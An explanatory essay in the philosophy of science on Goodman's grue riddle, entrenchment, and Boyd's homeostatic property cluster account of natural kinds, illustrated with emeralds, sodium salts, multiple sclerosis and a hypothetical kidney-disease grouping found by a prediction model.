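# Natural kinds as a ground for projecting concepts that have no record of use

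## Why is a concept with no record of use a problem for induction?

Induction is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. A chemist who has passed a current through many pieces of copper expects the next piece to conduct as well, and nearly everyone agrees that she reasons well. Not all inductions are good, however. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman contrasted the copper with a room in which one man turns out to be a third son, which gives no reason to think that the other men there are third sons too. A predicate is a phrase that is true of some things and false of others, such as "conducts electricity". Philosophers call a predicate *projectible* when the observed cases that fit it support expectations about unobserved cases, as they do for "conducts electricity" applied to copper but not for "is a third son" applied to men in a room.

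One long tradition explains the difference by natural kinds, groupings that reflect the structure of the world and not just the interests of whoever does the grouping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) says that grouping all samples of zinc together is natural, while grouping Trajan's column, the number two and Julius Caesar is arbitrary. "Cars manufactured in Germany" falls in between, since it is not arbitrary but does reflect human purposes. Kinds matter for induction because their members have much in common beyond the feature used to pick them out. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts them with "round and green things", a class that includes Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls, which share nothing else.

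If natural kinds ground induction, it should not matter whether anyone has a word for the kind yet. Richard Boyd and Hilary Kornblith defend a version of this view, on which a predicate supports induction when it picks out properties that causal processes keep together. A concept could then be fit for prediction before anyone had used it to predict anything. Goodman's new riddle of induction shows why this is hard to accept, or at least to act on.

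### Green, grue and entrenchment

Goodman set out the puzzle in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). It uses some future time t, say the start of 2050. A thing is *grue* if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if no one examines it before t and it is blue. Nothing has to change colour at t. An emerald that a jeweller found to be green last year is grue, and it will still be green and grue in 2060.

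Every emerald that anyone has examined so far was green, and each was examined before t, so by the definition each was also grue. Each emerald that is evidence for "all emeralds are green" is therefore also evidence for "all emeralds are grue". But the first emerald that a miner digs up after t will be green if all emeralds are green, and blue if all emeralds are grue.

More emeralds do not help. Write E for the record of all emeralds examined before t. Both generalisations imply that every stone in the record is green, so E is equally probable on either of them, and Bayes' theorem gives:

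P(all green | E) / P(all grue | E) = P(all green) / P(all grue)

Call an emerald "grue" if it is first examined before some future date and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. Every green emerald examined before that date fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, so even a million of them leave the odds between the two hypotheses unchanged. The reason to expect later emeralds to be green must therefore come from something other than the emeralds already examined.

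Goodman argued that we cannot reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a time. He defined *bleen* as the mirror image of grue: blue if examined before t, otherwise green. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, otherwise bleen", so to that speaker "green" would be the word whose definition mentions a time. Many readers feel that green and grue must differ in some further way, but the definitions are exactly symmetrical. This symmetry also means that we cannot reject a concept from an unfamiliar source merely because it is clumsy to define in ordinary words.

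Goodman's own solution depends on how people have used predicates in the past. They have projected "green", meaning they have used it in predictions that went beyond their evidence, many times, but they have hardly ever projected "grue". Goodman called a predicate's record of projection its *entrenchment*. When two hypotheses fit all the evidence but conflict about future cases, he favors the one whose predicate is much better entrenched. Entrenchment belongs to the class of things a predicate covers rather than to the word itself, so the French *vert* is as entrenched as "green". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* describes entrenched concepts as ones that people have used more than others and with success, but Goodman's measure counts only the projections people made, whether or not the predictions came true.

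A predicate that nobody has projected has no record of past projections to entrench it. Goodman did not want to exclude new predicates from science, so he let them inherit some entrenchment from established predicates to which they are suitably related. A new predicate without such relations has no entrenchment, so it loses to an established rival when their predictions differ, which is exactly when the new predicate would be worth having.

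Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, instead traced the puzzle to humans' "innate flair" for natural kinds, and argued that projectible predicates are those that refer to kinds, whose members resemble one another. Two green emeralds resemble each other in colour, but a green one and a blue one do not, even if both are grue. To explain why human judgements of resemblance should match anything in nature, he appealed to natural selection, which favoured creatures whose sense of similarity led them to good predictions.

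Quine applied the same idea to an older puzzle from Carl Hempel. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens". A green leaf is an instance of the second claim, so observing one seems to support the first. Quine answered that the complement of a projectible predicate need not be projectible. "Raven" may pick out a kind while "non-raven" picks out a jumble, in which case the leaf doesn't support the claim about ravens.

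Quine's step replaces the question of how often people have used a word with the question of what it refers to, and a new predicate can refer to a kind as well as an old one can. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the step rests on similarity, which is more troublesome than the notion it was meant to explain. Natural selection also gives us some reason to trust the resemblances our ancestors noticed, but none to trust a pattern spread over several hundred blood tests. In *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987), the computer scientist John McCarthy counted Quine's problem among those that AI research would do better to evade than to solve. The problem is harder to evade when a system forms groupings that no person gave it.

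### A group of patients with no name

Suppose several hospitals train a model on the blood tests, scans, prescriptions and clinic notes of 200,000 people with chronic kidney disease. The model uses a patient's first year of records to predict the next five years, and it does better than kidney specialists on patients whose records the engineers held back from training. The engineers then look inside the model and find that it treats about 900 of the patients alike. Doctors have no name for this group. Its members are of all ages and no single test result distinguishes them, but in nearly all of them kidney function held steady for three years and then fell fast. The engineers' software gives them the arbitrary label "group 17".

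A woman of 52 comes to the clinic, and her readings put her in group 17. Her specialist sees early, stable kidney disease and expects a slow decline over many years. The model predicts a sudden fall in the fourth year. Goodman wrote his rule for generalisations without exceptions, so it does not apply neatly to a conflict between two forecasts. Still, it suggests favouring the specialist's forecast, because doctors have made predictions from "early, stable kidney disease" for decades, while "group 17" has no such record.

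The problem would remain even if the specialist set her own category aside. Suppose group 17-bis consists of patients whom a clinic first sees before 1 January next year and who show the group 17 pattern, together with patients whom a clinic first sees after that date and who show some other pattern, such as that of group 4. So far the two groups have the same members and the same history of sudden decline. From January on, a doctor who projected from group 17-bis would expect the decline in different people than a doctor who projected from group 17 would. Past use gives us a reason to project "green" rather than "grue", but it can't help us choose between these two groups, because nobody has ever projected from either.

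Almost anyone would still back group 17, and probably rightly. It is much less clear what they would be relying on.

### Ground, tracking and warrant

The doubt about group 17 could be about the predicate's *ground*, which is what in the world, if anything, makes it projectible. It could be about what the model's grouping *tracks*, which is the feature of the world it responds to. Or it could be about *warrant*, which is what entitles the specialist, or anyone else, to rely on the grouping.

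Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, draws an argument from John Locke, who supposed that the hidden makeup of substances determines their observable properties. Suppose that every observed sample of a substance has shown a certain power because of its microstructure. That is a reason to expect the power in other samples only if there is reason to think their microstructure is relevantly similar. People have no such reason if they have drawn the boundaries of the substance arbitrarily. The argument also applies to kidneys. If one process caused the decline in all 900 patients and is also at work in the woman of 52, she will probably decline too. But if the patients declined for unrelated reasons, what happened to them is no evidence about her.

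Even if there is such a process, say a slow scarring around the small blood vessels of the kidney, the model's grouping may have nothing to do with it. Perhaps two of the hospitals give a certain drug to patients with a certain mix of readings and stop it after three years, and stopping it causes the decline. The same 900 people would appear in the records either way, but if stopping the drug is the cause, the woman's outlook depends on which hospital treats her. Ordinary words can also group different things together. "Jade" covers two distinct minerals, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, so a test on samples of one may mislead about the other.

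Boyd holds that a term refers to a kind through a suitable pattern of causal relations between instances of the kind and people's use of the term, and that it can do so even if nobody accepts the correct definition. This is encouraging for a concept that nobody can define, but it also means that no definition will settle what the concept tracks. Boyd was writing about terms in human languages, so applying his view to a pattern inside a model takes further argument.

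The missing record does the most damage to warrant. On Boyd's description of scientific practice, data lend a theory substantial support only under demanding conditions:

- the theory is projectible to begin with;
- it predicts or explains the data;
- the data also count against every projectible rival;
- the researchers have controlled for the artefacts that projectible theories would lead them to suspect.

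Whether we judge a theory projectible depends on how well it coheres with the best-confirmed background theories. No established theory mentions Group 17, so a kidney specialist cannot say with any confidence which rival explanations are serious or which artefacts to look for.

A record of use can also exist without a ground. Physicians reasoned from the four humours for centuries, supported by teachers, texts and apparent cures, but the categories matched no division in the body. A ground can also exist without a record. The scarring could be real, and the model's grouping could follow it closely, even though nobody had any reason to believe so. Goodman's account leaves little room for such a gap, because a predicate's record of projection both makes it projectible and entitles people to keep projecting it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science places him among the antirealists, who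 grant that some categories work better than others but deny that this is because they correspond to natural kinds. If Goodman is right, a concept with no record and no established relatives lacks both ground and warrant, whereas if Boyd is right, it may lack only warrant and could be a good concept that nobody yet has reason to trust.

The model's score on the patients whose records the engineers held back is evidence for projecting from group 17 to the woman of 52, and someone might even count training and testing as a record of use. A grouping that reflected nothing real about the patients would be unlikely to help a model beat specialists on patients new to it. But "grue" would also have passed any test that ended before t, and group 17-bis would pass any test that ended before January. A good score on patients from these hospitals also does not show that the cause of the decline in the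 900 will affect a woman at another hospital, or one at the same hospital after its doctors change what they prescribe. Her specialist would need some reason to think that it will.

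## What is a homeostatic property cluster kind?

The specialist would have such a reason if the members of group 17 shared a cause that works the same way in every hospital. Boyd used the term *homeostatic property cluster kinds*, or HPC kinds, for groups like this, in which a causal process keeps the shared properties together. He borrowed "homeostatic" from physiology, where homeostasis is the process by which a body, for example, keeps its temperature near 37°C in both hot and cold weather. The properties of a kind can be similarly stable, occurring together across many cases that differ in other ways.

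Boyd's short account from 1991 defines such a kind by the properties that often occur together and the mechanisms that make them do so. His essay *Homeostasis, Species, and Higher Taxa* (1999) gives a fuller account in eleven clauses. Philosophers often quote only the first two, although Boyd probably meant some of the other nine as necessary conditions too, as *Informationally-Connected Property Clusters* points out.

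### Boyd's eleven clauses

Clause 1 requires a family of properties that occur together in an important number of cases, for some reason other than logic. Every bachelor is unmarried, but only because of what "bachelor" means. Nothing in the meaning of "has protein in the urine" implies high blood pressure, so if doctors keep finding both in the same patients, the pattern needs an explanation.

Under clause 2, the properties occur together because some of them tend to favour the presence of the others, because underlying mechanisms tend to maintain them all, or both. In kidney disease, for example, properties favour one another. High blood pressure damages the kidneys, and damaged kidneys raise blood pressure, so a patient who starts with either tends to end up with both. A throat infection is an example of an underlying mechanism. It causes a sore throat and a fever, but neither symptom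 causes the other, so a lozenge that soothes the throat does nothing for the fever.

Simplified versions of the account tend to omit half of this clause. Chloé de Canson (2026), in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, observes that most writers treat the clause as if it mentioned only underlying mechanisms, and she does the same for convenience. Kornblith's 1993 summary, quoted in Magnus's *NK≠HPC* (2014), keeps the other half, that the properties of a kind "work to maintain and reinforce each other", even when the environment changes. His example was water, which he took to depend on the causal interplay of hydrogen and oxygen atoms. Boyd's full wording matters for group 17 because researchers could find no single hidden lesion in those 900 patients and still be dealing with an HPC kind.

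A causal cluster could also be trivial. Clause 3 therefore requires that the properties and mechanisms together produce effects that matter for theory or practice, as a sudden loss of kidney function does. Clause 9 adds that these effects matter enough to make the kind a natural one. Boyd needed some such requirement because of a worry that Magnus attributes to Dominic Murphy. Chartered accountants share many properties because they all passed the same exams, and if that makes them a natural kind, it is hard to see what would not be one. Magnus concludes that being a cluster with a cause cannot be what makes a kind natural. On his reading of Boyd, a kind is natural because it is fit for induction and explanation. This requires the category to match the causal structure of the world, which Boyd called accommodation. Many kinds are fit for induction and explanation because they are causal clusters,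 but electrons and chemical elements seem to be natural kinds without any mechanism that keeps their properties together.

Clauses 4, 5 and 7 are about words and their definitions. People apply some term to things that show most of the cluster (clause 4). The term's definition consists of some or all of the properties and mechanisms, and finding out which takes research, because no one could work it out from the term's meaning alone (clause 5). How much each one counts when a thing has only some of them is also a question for theory rather than for a dictionary (clause 7). Boyd contrasted "gene", whose definition should contain little convention, with "fish fork", whose definition is almost all convention. "Legally married in New York State" falls in between because it involves both consent, a psychological notion that matters for explaining what people do, and rules about which clergy may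 conduct a wedding.

Clauses 1 to 3 can hold for a kind that nobody has named, because the term in clause 4 plays no part in making the properties cluster. Clause 4 describes what has to happen before a word names the kind.

Clauses 6, 8 and 10 allow for vague boundaries. A thing may have only some of the properties, or only some of the mechanisms may operate in it (clause 6). In some of these cases, even knowing all the facts would not settle whether the thing belongs to the kind (clause 8). Boyd did not regard this vagueness as a defect that scientists should fix, because a sharper term would make them attend to causally insignificant differences or ignore causally significant similarities (clause 10).

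Boyd thought of a cluster as something with a history, which can change and remain the same cluster. Under the last clause (clause 11), the properties that qualify a thing for membership may therefore differ between periods or places while the term keeps its definition.

### A species that interbreeding holds together

Biological species were Boyd's favourite example. Horses typically have four legs and three gaits, eat plants, lead complex social lives and are prey to other animals. A horse need not have all of these properties. One that loses a leg is still a horse, and some horses have more than three gaits. But someone who learns that an animal is a horse can predict a great deal about it.

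Magnus describes causes at several scales. Processes in and around an animal's body keep its typical features together during its life, reproduction brings them together again in its offspring, and the generations form a single lineage. Boyd put most weight on interbreeding. Suppose a mutation makes the horses in one valley slightly taller. As long as they mate with horses from the next valley, the mutation can spread there, and the two populations stay alike. If a landslide closes the pass, each population accumulates its own changes, and over thousands of generations one cluster may become two. Boyd thought that biologists mention interbreeding when they define species that reproduce sexually because the exchange of genes is a large part of what keeps the other properties together.

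According to *Natural kinds in evolution and systematics*, a feature inside an animal, such as a gene or a bone, can help a biologist identify its species but can't define that species, because other members may lack the feature or their descendants may lose it.

Species also show why Boyd resisted sharper boundaries. Halfway through the separation of the two valleys' horses, those in one valley don't clearly belong to either the old species or a new one. A committee could rule that any horse above a certain height belongs to the new species. The rule would be easy to apply, but it would hide the fact that species form through intermediate populations, which is one of the main things biologists want to explain.

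Some philosophers of biology think the account fits species badly. *Taxonomy, Polymorphism, and History* (2005) objects that it concentrates on similarities between organisms, whereas many species contain stable differences. A honeybee queen and a worker differ in body, behaviour and lifespan, and these differences are as regular a feature of the species as anything the two have in common. The paper proposes to treat the distribution of traits in a population as the basic fact. A defender of Boyd could add conditional properties to the cluster, such as "becomes a queen if the colony feeds it as one". All female larvae share that property, and it supports predictions about each of them. However, the list would then no longer describe what a typical bee looks like. That seems acceptable if the list is meant to support induction, but it makes "similarity" a less helpful summary of the account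 than it first appears.

### Locke, strict definitions and family resemblance

Boyd developed the account in opposition to a view he found in Locke. Locke accepted that nature makes some things alike and others unlike, but held that sorting them into kinds is "the workmanship of the understanding". On this view, a kind is fixed by its *nominal essence*, the set of ideas that people attach to its name. For "gold" these might be yellow, heavy and easy to hammer into sheets. On Boyd's reading, the ideas in a substance's nominal essence need only be consistent, and the qualities need only be able to exist together in nature, so even "yellow, heavy and dug up on a Tuesday" would qualify.

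People can choose their words for an HPC kind, but not which properties go together or why. Boyd noticed that Locke himself sometimes came close to this view, recommending that people with experience of natural bodies define each sort by the qualities they found its members constantly shared. Ian Hacking (1991), in *On Boyd*, rejected this history, dating the tradition of natural kinds to about 1800 and denying that Locke had any part in it. The HPC account does not depend on which of them was right about Locke.

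A stricter way to define a kind is to give necessary and sufficient conditions, which are features that every member has and that nothing else has in combination. "Element with atomic number 79" does this for gold. Boyd pointed out that even in such cases, the kind interests scientists because many other properties accompany the defining ones. He asked why only a few of all these properties should define the kind. If all of them define it, and they are only imperfectly correlated, no short list of conditions can capture the resulting cluster.

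HPC kinds can sound like the *family resemblance* that Ludwig Wittgenstein had already described. He observed that board games, card games and ball games have no single feature in common but overlap in various ways, as the faces of relatives do. In the paper that Boyd was answering, Hacking wrote that what puts things into such families "is not nature but people in concert". If that were true of every cluster, HPC kinds would not be natural kinds, since their unity would come from human habits of grouping.

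Boyd replied that in a great many clusters the properties belong together because of causes, though in some they may belong together only by convention. For example, mares would still give birth to four-legged foals if everyone stopped using the word "horse".

Hacking and Boyd hardly disagreed about clusters. In his reply to Boyd, Hacking called HPC kinds the best recent contribution to the doctrine of natural kinds, and said that he and the writers he had discussed had never cared about necessary and sufficient conditions. He also complained that he had been misquoted, since the sentence about people in concert stated a thesis he had mentioned but not asserted. His own conjecture was that a great many family resemblance words rely on social factors, and he added that Wittgenstein had meant to contrast such words with the names of species.

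Hacking and Boyd did disagree about kinds of people. Hacking, who had studied categories such as multiple personality and child abuse, argued that people may behave differently because of a label they receive, and that the category then has to change to fit the new behaviour. Boyd accepted that classifying people can change them, but insisted that it does so through ordinary causes, and that merely adopting a category gives nobody any new causal powers. Hacking thought this reply was either empty or beside the point.

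The argument matters a little for group 17. If the hospitals tell doctors about the group, and the doctors begin treating its members in the second year, the sudden decline may disappear. Boyd can easily describe this as an intervention in the causes that the cluster depends on. But a doctor who kept predicting the decline from the old records would then be wrong, partly because the hospitals had announced the category.

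### Multiple sclerosis, from mechanism to prognosis

Multiple sclerosis is a case where much of the mechanism is known. Immune cells called T cells attach to myelin, the sheath that insulates nerve fibres, and damage it. They also signal to other immune cells, which travel to the site and do more damage. The loss of myelin leaves scarred patches called plaques and impairs signals along the fibres.

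De Canson uses this process to explain why the other features of the disease occur together:

- Plaques on the optic nerve impair vision, and plaques in the nerves that regulate the organs can cause bladder or heart symptoms.
- The plaques appear as lesions on scans of the brain and spinal cord.
- Drugs that suppress the immune system help many patients, because immune activity drives the damage.
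- Loss of myelin tends to get worse with time, so patients usually become more disabled.

These facts are very different, and without the mechanism a doctor would have little reason to infer one from another. A doctor who sees a lesion on a scan can expect the patient to respond to a drug because the drug suppresses the immune attack that produced the lesion, not because the lesion itself causes the response.

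Researchers do not yet know how the immune attack produces fatigue, the most debilitating symptom for many patients, or why patients with the same form of the disease respond differently to the same treatment. De Canson holds that the mechanism underlies these features whether or not anyone understands how. But de Canson argues only that anyone who already takes diseases to be natural kinds should take them to be HPC kinds, so the case of multiple sclerosis illustrates Boyd's account more than it supports it.

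The mechanism that sustains a disease is different from whatever started it. Smoking may lead to lung cancer in one person and coronary heart disease in another. Uncontrolled cell division maintains the cancer, while reduced blood flow through the arteries of the heart maintains the heart disease. So the specialist with her new patient would need to know what is going on in the 900 people's kidneys now, not only what they had been exposed to years ago.

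Multiple sclerosis also has forms that differ in finer detail. In the relapsing-remitting form, some immune cells help repair part of the lost myelin, and symptoms ease for a while. In the primary-progressive form, neither happens. De Canson argues that nothing in nature settles whether these are two diseases or two forms of one. A researcher can classify multiple sclerosis as a single disease when comparing it with Sjögren's disease, another autoimmune condition, while a doctor whose decision depends on the difference between the forms will classify them separately.

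The choice affects which predictions are safe. "Has multiple sclerosis" is a good basis for expecting lesions on a scan, since both forms involve loss of myelin, but a poor one for expecting remission. So a predicate can be projectible for one property and not for another, depending on how much of the mechanism its instances share.

This freedom has limits. Someone could invent a disease whose cases were all the cases of multiple sclerosis and all those of cardiovascular disease, but no single mechanism underlies just those cases, so they do not form an HPC kind. "Fever of unknown origin" does not name an HPC kind either. Doctors apply it to patients who share a symptom and need not share anything else, so one patient's recovery is little evidence that the next will recover. Group 17 might turn out to be like multiple sclerosis or like fever of unknown origin. When medical researchers find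 a new cluster of symptoms, they normally assume that it has a mechanism and look for it. This assumption is a sensible guide to research, but it does not guarantee that the mechanism exists.

### From three signs to a fourth

An invented example shows how much a shared mechanism can add to a prediction. Suppose 5% of the patients at a clinic have a certain mechanism, and doctors can check for six signs. Each sign occurs in 80% of the patients who have the mechanism and in 10% of those who do not. Within each group the signs are independent, so finding one does not change the chance of finding another.

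Any one sign then has a base rate of 13.5%:

0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.135

Now a doctor checks a patient for three of the signs and finds all of them. Among 10,000 patients at this clinic, 500 have the mechanism, and 256 of those 500 will show all three signs (500 × 0.8³). Of the 9,500 others, only about 10 will (9,500 × 0.1³). The probability that this patient has the mechanism is therefore:

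0.05 × 0.8³ / (0.05 × 0.8³ + 0.95 × 0.1³) ≈ 0.96

The doctor has not yet looked for the fourth sign. Its probability is 80% if the mechanism is present and 10% if it is absent, which gives:

0.964 × 0.8 + 0.036 × 0.1 ≈ 0.77

If the six signs had been independent, each with a base rate of 13.5%, the probability of the fourth would have stayed at 13.5% regardless of the first three. The table shows how the expectation grows when every sign the doctor has checked for is present.

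| Signs found | Probability of the mechanism | Probability of the next sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 13.5% |
| 1 | 30% | 31% |
| 2 | 77% | 64% |
| 3 | 96% | 77% |
| 4 | 99.5% | 80% |

Most of the gain comes from the first two or three signs. After that, the doctor is nearly sure of the mechanism, and further signs cannot raise the prediction above 80%, because the mechanism produces each sign only 80% of the time.

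With the same numbers, a strict definition would serve the doctor badly. Only 26% of the patients with the mechanism have all six signs (0.8⁶), so requiring all six would miss about three quarters of them. Requiring only one particular sign would admit 950 patients without the mechanism and only 400 with it. Requiring at least four of the six works much better, picking out about 451 of the 500 patients who have the mechanism and about 12 of the 9,500 who do not. But the cutoff of four has no special status, because a patient with three signs may well have the mechanism, and the mechanism is what makes the remaining signs likely.

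The doctor could reach 77% without knowing that there was a mechanism, by counting how often the fourth sign accompanied the other three in past patients. But that figure would not hold at a clinic where nobody had the mechanism. About one patient in a thousand there would still show the first three signs by coincidence, and that patient would have a 10% chance of showing the fourth.

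## How could a causal mechanism make a predicate projectible?

The doctor's figure of 77% holds only where the mechanism operates. Boyd thought all successful induction depends on causes in a similar way. According to his *accommodation thesis*, people can pick out true generalisations because they have fitted their categories and habits of inference to the causes that make those generalisations true.

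### Why sodium salts turn a flame yellow

Boyd illustrated the thesis with experiments on sodium salts. Suppose a chemist holds some table salt (sodium chloride) in a gas flame, and the flame turns yellow. She gets the same yellow from baking soda and washing soda, which also contain sodium. After twenty samples, she correctly concludes that all sodium salts turn a flame yellow.

Her results fit many other generalisations equally well. All her samples were white powders, so she could have concluded that white powders turn a flame yellow. But potassium chloride, which is also a white powder, turns a flame lilac. She could also have concluded that sodium salts turn a flame yellow until the end of 2049 and lilac from then on.

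A mechanism in the sodium atom explains why the chemist's actual conclusion was right. The heat of the flame lifts the atom's outermost electron to a higher energy level, and when the electron drops back, the atom gives off yellow light. This happens whichever salt the sodium came from, so the mechanism sustains her generalisation about all sodium salts, whereas being a white powder has no effect on a flame's colour. For Boyd, a generalisation is projectible when the causal structure of the world sustains it in this way.

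The chemist also needed a word for sodium to frame the right generalisation. Boyd wrote that kinds useful for induction must always "cut the world at its joints", and he held that scientists rely on established theories to judge what is projectible.

Massimi (2014), in *Natural Kinds and Naturalised Kantianism*, separates two conditions in Boyd's thesis. First, what chemists say about "sodium" tends to be roughly true of the things that have sodium's cluster of properties, and causes sustain this tendency. Second, the tendency explains how using the word helps chemists fit their inferences to the causal structure of the world. Both conditions apply within what Boyd called a *disciplinary matrix*, a family of inferential practices with shared concepts. Sodium is a natural kind for chemistry but need not be one for linguistics.

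Massimi worries that this counts too many things as natural kinds. Her example is *Brontosaurus*, a name that a nineteenth-century palaeontologist gave to a skeleton that, on her account, belonged to *Apatosaurus*. The name stayed in use in films, children's books and on an American postage stamp, so a matrix that included cinema as well as zoology might count it as a natural kind. But accommodation requires more than a use for a word. Film-makers do not use the name to predict what an undiscovered bone will look like, and Massimi grants that a palaeontology built around it would do badly at induction. When palaeontologists argued in 2015 that *Brontosaurus* was a separate genus after all, their evidence came from comparing skeletons.

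Boyd and Boyd (2019), in *Natural Kinds and Ceteris Paribus Generalizations*, use examples from chemistry to argue that natural kinds do more than appear in law-like generalisations used for prediction.

Philosophers who accept the accommodation thesis can also disagree about what a causal structure is. Boyd contrasts his realism with the empiricist tradition of David Hume. Humeans think causal structure consists of regular patterns, such as heated sodium atoms giving off yellow light, whereas realists think the pattern exists because of what the atoms are like. The Humean version explains less, because if the behaviour of sodium atoms is just a wider regularity than the one the chemist noticed, someone can still ask why the wider regularity should continue.

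### Kornblith's two questions

In *Inductive inference and its natural ground*, Kornblith (1993) combined Boyd's account of kinds with a theory of the human mind. He asked what both the world and we must be like for us to know the world.

Kornblith's answer to the first question was that the world contains natural kinds. He argued that unless something bound properties together, any set of them would be compatible with any other, and nobody could infer one property from another. If animals could differ in ten yes-or-no features, such as having feathers or a beak, there would be 1,024 possible combinations. If all of them were equally common, knowing nine of an animal's features would still leave a 50% chance of its having the tenth. But if only four of the combinations existed, two well-chosen features could be enough to infer the other eight. Kornblith thought the real world was more like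 the second case, because only some combinations of properties are stable.

Kornblith argues from the success of science that there are natural kinds. In a passage quoted in Sankey's *Induction and Natural Kinds Revisited* (2021), he imagines that the categories of the mature sciences only grouped things by obvious features that happened to interest people. It would then be "utterly miraculous" that scientists who use those categories tend to predict accurately. Their success would be no surprise if the categories corresponded, at least approximately, to real kinds. This is an *inference to the best explanation*. Kornblith accepts that there are kinds because their existence would explain the success better than anything else would. Sankey compares the argument to Hilary Putnam's, that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true.

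Massimi's discussion of the ether shows how much this argument can establish. In the early nineteenth century, physicists knew several stable facts about light. For example, a beam that passes through two slits casts light and dark bands on a screen, and a small disc in a beam's path casts a shadow with a white spot at its centre. Many physicists explained these facts by the ether, a medium they thought carried light waves. There is no ether. The physicists' success was therefore good evidence that something held the pattern together, but much weaker evidence that they had identified it. Kornblith could answer that he had mature sciences and approximate correspondence in mind, and that electromagnetic waves behave much as physicists expected waves in the ether to behave.

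Some good inductions do not seem to depend on natural kinds. For example, we can infer that stepping in front of a fast car is dangerous, though cars are not a natural kind. Sankey (1997), in *Induction and Natural Kinds*, replied that the danger comes from a large mass moving at high speed, so being hit by a car is much like being hit by a charging buffalo. By 2021 he had accepted that some inductions have no such connection to kinds. Someone who has seen a particular potted plant always thrive after watering can infer that it will probably do so next time, without thinking of its species. Sankey now claims only that kinds explain a large and important class of inductions. So failing to find a kind behind group 17 would not by itself show that the grouping was useless for prediction.

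Kornblith answered the second question by arguing that human minds suit a world of kinds. On his view, our concepts have an innate structure that presupposes kinds, and our natural ways of inferring tend to give us true beliefs where there are kinds to reason about. Sankey illustrates simple inductions with a borrowed example, in which a traveller sees one platypus, notices its webbed feet and expects all the others to have them. If platypuses either all have such a feature or all lack it, one animal is enough to settle the matter, even though the traveller seems to be jumping to conclusions.

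The same habit is unreliable in other cases. Bassford (2022), in *An Intuitive Solution to the Problem of Induction*, describes a friend who draws several red beans in a row from a bag. If the bag is large and half its beans are red, three draws in a row will be red one time in eight, and anyone who then expects a fourth red bean will be wrong half the time. Being in the bag doesn't determine a bean's colour, whereas the biology of platypuses determines what their feet are like. Kornblith described the match between human habits and the world's kinds as a "dovetail" fit.

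This may explain why people learn so quickly about animals and metals. But it gives the specialist no reason to trust group 17, because no innate habit would have led her to notice it.

### Why emeralds are green and not grue

An emerald is a crystal of the mineral beryl, usually with traces of chromium. The chromium absorbs much of the red and violet light that enters the stone, so the light that comes out looks green. Leaves and traffic lights are green for different reasons, so green things are not an HPC kind. Emeralds are a better candidate, and their makeup keeps their colour in the cluster of properties they share.

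Every emerald that people have examined so far is both green and grue, so the record of which properties occur together cannot separate the two predicates, but the causal mechanism can. Chromium colours an emerald in the same way whether or not anyone has examined it. An emerald examined before 2050 is grue if it is green, but any other emerald is grue only if it is blue, and no known process makes emeralds blue if they stay unexamined until 2050. On the HPC account, "green" is therefore projectible for emeralds and "grue" is not, regardless of how often people have used either word.

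The verdict depends on the facts about emeralds. Anyone who projected "grue" would be right if all the emeralds in the upper layers of rock were green, all those in the lower layers were blue, and miners were going to reach the lower layers in 2050.

Group 17-bis, which switches from the group 17 pattern to the group 4 pattern on 1 January, could be projectible for a similar reason. If the hospitals replaced their blood analysers on 1 January, and the new machines gave different readings for the same disease, patients who would once have shown the group 17 pattern might start to show the group 4 pattern. A doctor who projected from group 17-bis would then make better forecasts than one who used group 17. Boyd can accept such cases, because he held that people have to investigate the world to find out what is projectible.

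Sankey reports the philosopher Bruce Langtry's doubt about using natural-kind terms to rule out "grue". "Grue" is defined using "green" and "blue", which may themselves be natural-kind predicates, so it is unclear how the appeal could exclude it. The doubt is fair if any predicate built from projectible terms is supposed to be projectible itself. But a predicate needs causes that sustain its projection, whatever terms define it. For example, "is an emerald or a raven" combines two projectible terms, and no mechanism connects emeralds to ravens.

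### Can a mechanism be grue-like too?

Someone determined to project "grue" does not have to accept this chemistry. The explanation of why emeralds are green relies on a law, roughly that chromium in beryl absorbs red and violet light, and all the evidence for this law comes from before 2050. The same evidence fits a grue-like law, on which chromium absorbs red and violet light in emeralds first examined before 2050 and everything except blue light in the rest. If the grue-like law is true, a mechanism makes the remaining emeralds blue.

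We cannot dismiss the grue-like law as absurd because it makes chromium affect some stones differently from others. A speaker of "grue" and "bleen" would say the same of the ordinary law, since to that speaker the grue-like law is the uniform one, making every emerald grue. Explaining the absorption of light by the behaviour of electrons would not help, because the laws about electrons also rest on evidence from before 2050, and someone could write grue-like versions of them.

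Taking more measurements before 2050 leaves the odds between the two laws unchanged, because both laws imply every result that anyone gets before then. Examining more emeralds failed to help for the same reason.

An appeal to mechanism therefore seems circular, because we can learn from the mechanism that "green" is projectible only if we already know which descriptions of the mechanism are projectible.

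Massimi argues against Boyd that more than one causal structure is compatible with the same cluster of observable properties. Scientists might have developed a "gruified mineralogy" that fitted all the data up to now and led them to infer a different structure beneath the same cluster. Realists usually answer that actual mineralogy has been successful. Massimi replies that if "successful" means fitting all the evidence so far, the gruified version is just as successful. If it means that mineralogy will also predict future cases correctly, realists are assuming what Goodman's riddle puts in doubt.

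Massimi herself proposes that natural kinds are clusters of observable properties that have held up in experiments and survived changes in scientists' concepts. She does not appeal to unobservable causes. On her view, the kinds we now project are those that remain after a long process in which people tried and discarded many others. This may explain what happened to many bad categories, but it does not explain what is wrong with "grue". No experiment before 2050 could have eliminated "grue", because it agrees with "green" about every emerald examined until then. Her proposal also offers little ground for projecting a new concept, which has not yet been through this process.

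Boyd replies to Hacking that adopting a category changes the world only through ordinary causes. This reply is also relevant to whether mechanisms depend on how people describe them. Boyd contrasts his position with a view he finds in the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, that chemists' theories help determine the causal properties of the atoms they study. If Boyd is right, the chromium in an unmined emerald absorbs the same light whatever language the miners speak.

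This reply depends on the difference between restating a law in unfamiliar words and proposing a different law. If someone translated the ordinary law into the language of "grue" and "bleen", it would still predict green stones, whereas the grue-like law predicts blue ones. So the two laws are competing claims about the same stones, and at most one of them is true.

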